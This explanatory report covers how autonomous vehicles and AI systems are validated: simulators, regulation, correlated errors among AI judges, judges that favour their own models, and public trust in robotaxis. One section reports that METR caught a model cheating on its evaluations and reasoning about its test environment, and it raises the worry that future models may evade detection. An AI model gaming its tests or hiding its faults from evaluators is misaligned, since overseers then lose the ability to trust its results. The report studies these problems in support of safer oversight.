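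Simulation can reduce the number of real tests even more for driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) combined real drives with reconstructions of the same scenes to estimate how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. Pairing 138 real drives with simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone would have. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, much higher than for the robot arm. But the reduction may not be as large for estimating crash rates, because hardly any drives include a crash, while every drive provides a closest distance.

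A few pairs of real and simulated trips therefore cannot correct an estimate of a very rare failure. If a delivery robot injures someone once in 10 million trips, 100 paired trips will almost certainly include no injuries in reality, and probably none in simulation. The measured correction would then be zero, even if the simulator underestimated injuries a thousandfold. Engineers can instead compare things they can measure on every trip, such as stopping distance, and argue that a simulator that gets these right will also get the injury rate right. That argument belongs in a safety case, where an assessor can question whether it holds in particular conditions, such as on wet leaves.

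### What regulators require

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that simulators are credible, as well as for simulation results. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). They must also use track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring and reporting the vehicles' performance after deployment, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that they need a comprehensive safety case.

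*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft rules rely on a "safety assurance" approach instead of explicit performance metrics, while putting significant weight on the credibility of tests. Sidley's account suggests that the draft sets no single credibility score that every simulator must reach. A manufacturer would then have to argue that its simulator is accurate enough for the claim it supports, and the authorities would have to judge the argument. GlobalAutoRegs describes a companion guidance document that covers ways of assessing simulators and tests to confirm compliance, which officials were still refining in 2026.

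Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM said they would take effect in roughly a month, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may differ because the UN prepared two legal instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation. The European Union supports the new rules. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, already required manufacturers to assess the credibility of the virtual tools they used to seek approval.

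In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that virtual tests of automated vehicles are trustworthy. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first of its kind and gives developers, test organisations and regulators a common method. This would make claims like Waabi's easier for outsiders to compare, provided that companies publish enough information.

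### Predictions before deployment

The most convincing evidence would be a failure rate that a company predicted before deployment and others checked afterwards. Before opening in a new city, a robotaxi company could give the regulator its software version, its operating conditions and the crash rate its simulator predicts. Suppose the simulator predicts 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and the fleet then drives 20 million miles. If the prediction is right, the fleet should have about 26 crashes, although the total would usually fall between 16 and 36 by chance. If there were 50, the simulator would have badly underestimated the risk.

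The company should make separate predictions for wet nights, school streets and other conditions, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the total. Deaths would still be too rare for the company to check its predictions of them quickly. A simulator that predicts the number of crashes correctly might also misjudge how severe they are, and so get the number of deaths wrong.

Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo predicts crash rates before it releases new software. If Waymo published those predictions in advance, other people could compare them with the crashes that followed. When a prediction failed, engineers could use the new data to improve the simulator, as Kochenderfer recommends. They would then need to test it with a new prediction, perhaps for another city, because a simulator adjusted to fit last year's crashes might be no better at predicting next year's.

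## Whether AI judges share the faults of what they judge

Even a perfectly realistic simulator only records what a system did, and someone still has to decide whether that behaviour was acceptable. Developers with more records than people can read give part of this job to AI judges. An AI judge might read the log of a drive and flag a car that passed too close to a cyclist. It might watch a video of the care robot to decide whether it lowered the patient safely, or read a software agent's log to check that it deleted only the files its user wanted deleted. Missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, which wastes an engineer's afternoon, because the fault can reach the public.

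### Waymo's Critic and Reference Driver

Waymo's judge is a program called the Critic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, it examines the millions of miles that the company's cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can study the hardest cases. When it flags poor driving, Waymo generates better responses to the same situation and trains its driving software, the Driver, on them. The company then tests the new version in its simulator and uses the Critic again to confirm the fix.

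The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from one large AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company adapts this model to each job, then trains smaller models to imitate the results. It presents the shared model as a strength and describes a "virtuous cycle" of improvement, presumably because anything the model learns about roads can help with all three jobs.

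The foundation model's mistakes could spread in the same way. If the model has seen few mobility scooters and tends to treat them as parked objects, the Driver might pass a woman on a scooter too fast, the Simulator might generate scooters that never move, and the Critic might find nothing wrong with either. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". That risk might remain if the Critic comes from the same model as the Driver.

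A common origin doesn't prove that the Driver and the Critic make the same mistakes. Waymo trains them for different tasks, and the Critic can examine a whole recording without having to react in a fraction of a second. A separate validation layer in the car also checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and experts add their judgement before a release. But the validation layer uses AI too, and neither of Waymo's posts gives a figure for how often the Critic misses the Driver's mistakes.

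In June 2026, Waymo introduced a different kind of judge, the Reference Driver, developed from research with Delft University of Technology. It simulates how a careful, competent person would respond to a dangerous situation, so that Waymo can compare its car's response. Waymo's earlier model of an attentive driver mainly estimated when a person would react. The new one also simulates whether they would brake, swerve or do both, and can simulate them slowing down before a conflict develops. It relies on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to minimise surprise. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) tested a model of this kind on three situations: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. The paper reported that the model explained a wide range of findings about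 how people respond.

The Reference Driver's standard comes from research on people, so a gap in the foundation model does not necessarily affect it. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, which lets outsiders examine the standard. But the Reference Driver assesses only how well a car avoids collisions, so blocking an ambulance would not count against the car. It also depends on an accurate description of the scene. If the car's software failed to record the woman on the scooter, the simulated human would not slow down for her either.

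### Why a judge's accuracy is not enough

Suppose a driving system misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and its judge misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, 1 hazard in 100,000 gets past both. If the judge instead misses half of the hazards the system misses, 1 in 2,000 gets past both, fifty times as many.

| Out of 100,000 hazards | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the system | 100 | 100 |
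| Missed by the judge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 50 |

The judge catches 99 percent of hazards in both columns, so its overall accuracy does not show how much protection it gives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of wrongly accepting an output as

Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted, given that it is wrong).

The second term, the share of the system's misses that the judge also misses, is 1 percent in the first column and 50 percent in the second. To estimate it, engineers have to test the judge on the system's actual errors. A cruder judge that missed 1 hazard in 10, independently of the system, would let through only 1 hazard in 10,000, a fifth as many as the more accurate judge whose errors overlap with the system's.

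### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The benefit is greatest if the versions fail independently. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating their output as correct whenever the two agreed. An AI judge that approves a system's decision provides much the same kind of evidence.

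In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

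The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Some checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. The researchers blamed these faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics and did not think the instructions were ambiguous.

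The researchers warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded in a follow-up that minor differences in how the teams worked would not greatly reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

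In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programs as the programmers. They obtained 48 working versions by varying the coding agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the versions failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

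Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. A majority vote protects against a fault only if at least two of the three programs lack it.

### Shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's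 answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the work of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. The researchers also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

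Adding more judges may therefore help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula:

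effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten AI judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not eliminate their shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

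In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found less overlap between judges' errors on a task closer to safety testing. They gave AI judges the logs of coding agents and asked whether each agent had met a specific requirement. The errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 21 percent on these logs and 16 percent on research reports. The best judge scored 89.4 out of 100 on the logs, close to the human score of 90.5. In one example of an error, adapted from a real case, an agent rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed a confidential instruction while refusing, and the judge wrongly decided that the agent had kept the instruction confidential.

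The judges probably shared more mistakes than chance would produce at their level of accuracy, so their errors were not fully independent. The results may differ from Kohli's partly because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, whereas a third of Kohli's items were those on which people disagreed most. If so, AI judges would be safer to use for questions with definite answers, such as whether a car crossed a solid line, than for questions such as whether it drove considerately.

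### Judges that favour their own models

AI judges can also favour the model they run on. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Because this compares different rankings of the same answer, a model that writes good answers does not appear biased merely for ranking them highly. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names did not fix it.

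A judge can also be lenient toward a different model from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of models and never let a judge assess its own output. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. They also found their own family's wording easier to predict, which may be part of the reason. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judge's choice in 55 percent of cases.

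*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found that AI judges were only modestly lenient toward models from their own family, and that this leniency did not substantially change the models' rankings. As with simulators, accurate rankings are more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether to approve one.

Most of this evidence concerns text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found similar favouritism in judges that also read images. Those judges are a little closer to one that assesses a drive, but they were still assessing what models wrote, and a preference for familiar wording may not affect a program that assesses steering and braking. For the Critic, hazards that both it and the Driver miss are probably a bigger concern than favouritism.

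### Systems that exploit or recognise their tests

Training a system with an AI judge can leave it with the faults that the judge misses, even if the two have nothing in common at first. Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning, using the Simulator and the Critic. If the Critic failed to flag cars that pass cyclists too closely at dusk, training would not discourage close passes, and might encourage them if they saved time. Training would also remove faults that the Critic does detect, so a growing share of the remaining faults would be ones that it misses. The judge for the final check, like the tester, should therefore have played no part in training.

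Some software agents exploit their tests. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

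Systems might also behave differently if they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. A judge that sees only test records cannot distinguish such a model from a safe one. METR thinks that ruling out such evasion would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not usually have before a release.

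### Who tests the tester

If an AI judge needs checking, so does a second AI judge that checks it. Developers can end this regress by testing whether a judge catches faults they already know about, or by having people look at what happened.

Engineers can plant known faults in recorded drives and count how many the judge catches. By the 3/n rule, a judge that catches all of 300 planted faults probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 faults of the same kind. But engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and these may be easier to catch. A harder test would use the system's own past failures, if the judge had not trained on them. If the Critic passed 100 of 200 logged incidents that the Driver had handled badly, Waymo would have found the overlap in the second column of the table above.

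Developers can also use judges that work in different ways. A model from another company may help, but Kim and colleagues' results show why developers should measure the overlap in errors instead of assuming that it is small. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs fail differently. To do the same for a driverless car, developers might use a roadside camera and a simple program that measures the gap between the car and a cyclist. The program could not assess whether the car had driven politely, but it could catch a pass at 30 centimetres, and it would share neither sensors nor a foundation model with the Driver.

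People can check a sample of the judge's decisions, but this is slow. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 outputs, or roughly 12 minutes each. The two groups of labellers agreed only 90 percent of the time. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, statistical corrections can at most halve the number of reliable labels needed.

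A random sample will also usually miss rare errors. If 1 hazard in 2,000 gets past both the system and the judge, a person who reviews 1,000 approved hazards has about a 40 percent chance of finding one. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on drives that passengers complained about or that judges disagreed on. They should still sample some unanimous approvals, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9 percent of the items they all agreed on. Reviewers also need the original camera footage. If they see only the software's reconstruction of the scene, and it has left out the woman on the scooter, they will approve the drive too.

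## Whether people's trust follows the evidence

Testing prevents harm only if people act on the results. Suppose tests show that a city's robotaxis crash a third as often as human drivers, and that the driver-assistance feature in a new family car needs constant supervision. A woman who refuses the robotaxi as too dangerous, then watches a film while her own new car steers itself, trusts the taxi too little and her car too much. A better simulator would not have prevented either mistake. Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what each machine can do, but experiments and surveys suggest that people often trust machines too much or too little.

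### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). A robot first led volunteers to a meeting room to fill in a survey. In some versions it made mistakes on the way, some more obvious than others. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the fire alarm went off. When the volunteers came out, the robot directed them away from the route they had come in by, contradicting a standard emergency exit sign.

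TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that the experiment had 42 volunteers, most of them college students. About 95 percent followed the robot or stayed beside it. Some followed it even after a researcher had apologised that it was broken. Most volunteers later explained that the robot seemed to know more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray.

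Treating the 42 volunteers as one group gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 84 to 99 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers divided the volunteers among several versions of the experiment, and each version had too few people to show how much any particular mistake mattered. The observed 95 percent also includes people who only stood next to the robot, perhaps waiting for better guidance.

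The staging is a bigger problem than the sample. Volunteers who guessed the fire was fake had no reason to hurry to the nearest exit, and may have wanted to see what the researchers had planned. They had also just been told to follow the robot. When they said nobody would program it to mislead them, they were expressing trust in the university as much as in the robot. Repeating the experiment with a human guide who made the same mistakes would show how much of the effect came from the robot.

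In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth and colleagues tested trust outside the laboratory. They put a robot outside the locked door of a university dormitory, where it asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time, and people on their own did so about 80 percent of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen participants suspected the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

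A box of food is no evidence that a robot is safe, since an attacker could easily buy the food. But people who think a robot could be a bomb may still consider that very unlikely and open the door out of politeness. The people in the experiment were also not depending on the robot for anything. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in the building's security than of trust.

*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, reviews several related experiments. In one, by Salem and colleagues, participants carried out most of a faulty robot's odd requests, even when this damaged property or leaked information. In another, a robot persuaded people to reveal personal details and gamble money. These studies show the same pattern in other tasks, but they differ too much from the staged-fire experiment to count as replications. They also don't establish whether someone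 who obeys a robot in an experiment is really obeying the researcher.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people defer to a machine despite conflicting information, such as following a robot when an exit sign points the other way. Automation complacency is when people have stopped looking for such information. A brighter exit sign might help someone who has not noticed it, but would do little for someone who has read it and believes the robot instead.

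### Drivers who supervise Level 2 cars

Drivers of Level 2 cars face real danger, with no researcher nearby to keep them safe. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) cites research in which some drivers turned to other tasks while the car was steering, and studies in which drivers frequently switched these systems off or stopped using them. Drivers therefore both misuse and disuse the same technology, and averaging their trust would hide both.

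Some misuse may come from a mistaken belief about what the car can do. In a 2023 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 22 percent of respondents expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet. Clearer names might correct that belief, but would not stop drivers from being inattentive.

Crash records rarely show which of these causes was responsible. Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026) summarises the NTSB's findings on two crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. Both cars were using Ford's Level 2 system, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact in either crash. The findings don't show whether the drivers trusted the car too much or had stopped paying attention. Two crashes are also not enough to estimate the rate of misuse, because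 nobody knows how often other drivers caught similar errors in time.

Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust in Level 2 systems rose while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell, according to an annual AAA Foundation survey of about 2,000 Americans. Respondents watch a video that explains the levels, then say how much they would trust a given level of automation "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". The Foundation surveyed 316 of the drivers both early and late in that period. Of those who had first preferred a Level 4 or Level 5 car, 57 percent later chose a lower level.

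The safety evidence does not support this shift. Over roughly the same years, Waymo's Level 4 taxis built up the safety record that IIHS compared favourably with that of human drivers. The evidence for Level 2 is mixed. The Foundation cites studies suggesting that Level 2 systems can improve safety, while Koopman and Widen cite an estimate that early users of one such system crashed more often when it was on.

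Drivers' distrust is partly defensible. The Foundation asked about levels of technology, not about Waymo, and someone who remembers Cruise could reasonably doubt the whole industry. Nobody can buy a Level 5 car, so there is no safety record for distrust of it to contradict. But drivers also became less worried about relying too much on Level 2 systems, and by 2025 only 44 percent were very or extremely concerned about it. This trend is uncomfortable because Level 2 systems need an alert driver to supervise them.

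### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they are wary of driverless cars, but how wary they seem depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71 percent of adults would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), only 7 percent said a driverless car is currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person, while 65 percent said the car driven by a person is safer.

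A poll by the research company Cox Automotive, reported on 1 October 2026, appears much more favourable. It found that 55 percent of Americans are open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Scripps News did not give the sample size or the exact question. AAA's annual survey from January 2025 falls in between. AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers and found 61 percent afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA Idaho reported that only 13 percent would trust one, up from 9 percent a year earlier. In October 2025, Gallup asked which option was safest on US roads, and 13 percent named fully driverless vehicles, down from 18 percent in 2018.

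| Survey | Date | Favourable answer | Share giving it | Say they have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October 2025 | Driverless vehicles are the safest option | 13% | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, 5,119 adults | February 2026 | At least somewhat comfortable riding | 23% | 5% |
| YouGov, 1,112 adult citizens | May 2026 | A driverless car is safer than an average person | 7% | 4% |
| Cox, from Scripps News | Reported October 2026 | Open to using robotaxis | 55% | 18% |

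People can give some of the four favourable answers and not others without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks human drivers are safer might still be open to a robotaxi for a short trip home from a bar. But even in the last column, which concerns a plain fact, the estimates range from 4 to 18 percent. The service's expansion between the polls cannot explain why YouGov found fewer riders than Gallup had seven months earlier. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the range, so small changes between one company's poll and another's mean little.

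These surveys are consistent with busy taxis, because a taxi company can fill its cars even if most residents never use them. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* notes that Waymo has had no trouble finding customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. In YouGov's poll, 19 percent of people believed that driverless taxis were available in their town, and only 3 percent, or about one in six of that group, had ridden in one there.

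People can refuse to ride in a self-driving car without undertrusting it. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 American consumers in March 2026, according to TechYes. CoMotion reports that 53 percent said they would never take a self-driving taxi, and 42 percent would still refuse even if assured that it was completely safe. Some may not have believed the assurance, and others may have had objections unrelated to safety. Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego study of 4,631 adults, surveyed in late 2021, in which 85 percent expected ride-hailing and delivery workers to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles. Someone who refuses a robotaxi to protect those jobs may still have an accurate view of its crash rate.

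YouGov's safety question is better evidence of undertrust, because YouGov asked directly which car is safer. Respondents may have had in mind any driverless car in any weather, and the published record covers mainly one company in a few cities. Even so, the 65 percent who preferred the average driver seem to be wrong about the driverless taxis that Americans are most likely to encounter.

### After a first ride or a crash

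People who have ridden in driverless cars view them more favorably. Pew found that 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. In the Cox poll, 83 percent of riders said the experience had improved their opinion, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

Pew's comparison cannot show how much of the difference the ride caused, because people already comfortable with robotaxis are more likely to order one. The Cox figure is a little better in this respect because it reflects a change in people's views, but it relies on their memory of what they used to think. To measure the effect, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of reluctant people and survey everyone a month later.

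Even if riding in autonomous cars does make people trust them, that trust may be poorly founded. At the crash rate IIHS found, a Waymo would have a reportable crash on about one in 156,000 five-mile rides. A car ten times as dangerous as an average human driver would crash on about one in 5,000. Nearly every first-time passenger would have an uneventful trip in either car. From a smooth ride, a passenger can learn that the car brakes gently and finds the right address, but almost nothing about its risk of a rare crash.

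In June 2026, an advocacy group called Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States polled three Texas cities. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that 36 percent of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston, where Waymo did not open its service to everyone until August. Familiarity might explain the difference, but Austin's residents may also have been keener on new technology to begin with. Most people polled there still weren't convinced the vehicles were safe, and the city has received dozens of complaints about Waymos stalling, speeding or crashing.

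News of a crash can quickly reduce trust in self-driving cars. After Uber's crash in Tempe and several others, Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share of drivers who told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in one had risen from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent the following spring. Cox found a similar change over a longer period. The share of consumers who said they would never buy a Level 5 car rose from 30 percent in 2016 to 49 percent by August 2018, according to Auto Dealer Today.

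But fear does not follow crashes closely. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that AAA's figure jumped from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, then slipped to 66 percent in 2024. AAA released the 2023 figure months before Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian that October, so the largest rise came before the best-documented crash, and the figure fell slightly afterward. AAA's director of automotive research said he had not expected such a decline in trust. With about 1,000 drivers in each survey, chance could produce a difference of around four points, enough to explain the slight fall but not the jump.

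A sudden loss of trust after a single crash can be rational, even though one crash seldom changes a fleet's estimated crash rate by much. A crash can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, or that the company withholds information from regulators. The Cruise crash revealed both. On that evidence, Americans had more reason to change their minds in late 2023 than in the year before.

### Why attitudes and behaviour disagree

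In Salem's experiment, participants considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but were just as willing to do what it asked. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people responded sensibly to the faults, while one who recorded only their actions would have thought that people hadn't noticed them.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. They tested the most popular one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed for automation in 2000. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12 items, assuming that distrust is the opposite of trust.

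In an online study, Scharowski and colleagues asked 1,485 people to rate examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The ratings fitted a single scale poorly, and the fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes.

Combining trust and distrust into a single score can hide important differences. Suppose people mark each item from 1 to 7. The pharmacist, who uses her delivery robot every day but watches it closely in the rain, averages 6 on the trust items and 5.5 on the distrust items. Her new assistant, who has hardly thought about the robot, averages 3.5 and 2. Reversing the distrust scores and averaging all 12 items gives both of them about 4.5. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that they feel the same about the robot, although the pharmacist is much more likely both to send it out and to check on it.

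Visser and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was little evidence for separating trust from distrust. This study provides some, but it is not conclusive, because people often respond differently to negatively worded questions whatever the subject, which can make one attitude look like two. The participants also only watched the AI and had nothing to lose if it failed, so their answers cannot show whether distrust would have made them rely on it less.

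Circumstances also keep some people from doing what they say they would, since many of those who told Cox they were open to robotaxis live in cities without any. J.D. Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners and found that they were more comfortable with self-driving trucks carrying goods than with any other use it asked about. Yet only 16 percent were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated semi-truck, so people seem to answer differently when they imagine themselves near the machine.

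### Whether test results would change minds

DeepSafe, a British project, has tried to connect AI testing with public trust. Its partners include the AI company dRISK, the simulation companies Claytex and rFpro, Imperial College London, and DG Cities, which studies public attitudes. DG Cities' *Trust us* explains that they want to put self-driving software through an "AI Driving Test" of difficult situations in a simulator, and to learn whether showing people how it performs affects their trust. The article doesn't report any measured effect. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73 percent of Britons uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the eight countries.

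DG Cities argues that the industry must demonstrate safety, especially for vulnerable groups, before asking people to trust it. Most Britons have not seen a driverless car, so they have little basis for judging one. Public test results would give them some evidence and let critics examine the situations that the developer chose. DG Cities also acknowledges that vivid simulations of near-disasters could frighten people and damage trust.

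American polls offer some support for the idea that tests would reassure people. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81 percent of adults were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Sixty-one percent said their concerns would be addressed if companies had to meet minimum government safety requirements, and 76 percent wanted a "vision test" for the cars. The organisation campaigns for such rules, though, and people are not very good at predicting how they will feel. J.D. Power's surveys, described in Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026), are less encouraging. The share of people who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent in two years, while confidence in it stayed flat. However, people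 who can define the term may not know how often the cars crash.

The polling also supports the opposite worry, that a safety certificate would make people trust the cars too much. The 61 percent who said government requirements would settle their concerns had not been told what the requirements were. If a weak test would reassure them as much as a strict one, their trust would depend on the certificate rather than on how safe the car was. An AI tester or judge could make this worse if people assumed, like the volunteers in the staged fire, that it knew more than they did. Few passengers would ask whether the simulator included snow or whether the judge had the same weaknesses as the driving software.

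An experiment could compare these possibilities by varying both the car's safety and the information. Suppose researchers offer people rides in one of two cars. Car A crashes once per million miles and car B crashes four times, but both have passed the same lenient test. The results might look like this.

| Information people receive | Would ride in car A | Would ride in car B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
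| "Passed the AI driving test" | 60% | 60% |
| Crash rates | 60% | 20% |

In this invented example, the pass mark raises ridership by 20 points but does not help anyone tell which car is safer. Publishing the crash rates moves people from the more dangerous car to the safer one but leaves average ridership at 40 percent, so a company that measured only the average would conclude that publishing them had failed. A study of whether test results "build trust" can miss this effect unless it includes a system that people ought to avoid.

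The same method could test explanations and displays of uncertainty. A Level 2 car might warn its driver that it is unsure about an approaching left turn, so that she pays attention to it. But she might then assume that she is safe whenever there is no warning. Uber's car gave no alert in Tempe when it began its one-second pause, and a driver who expected to be warned would have had even less reason to look up. Researchers would therefore need to test how drivers react to failures that come without a warning, as well as to those that the car predicts.

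Test results could also change the behaviour of people who never ride in the cars. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, about a fifth of Americans said they would cross a road more readily if the approaching car drove itself. If a company advertised that its cars had stopped for every simulated pedestrian, more people might step out without looking. The cars would then have less room to stop than in the test, so people's trust in the results could raise the cars' real failure rate.

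Companies can prevent some overtrust without changing what people believe about the vehicles. In the Advocates poll, 74 percent of adults wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their driverless vehicles can operate safely and to keep the vehicles within them. A robotaxi service that refuses bookings when snow is forecast protects even passengers who have never read its test results. This approach is harder to apply to supervised cars, because their safety also depends on the driver paying attention.
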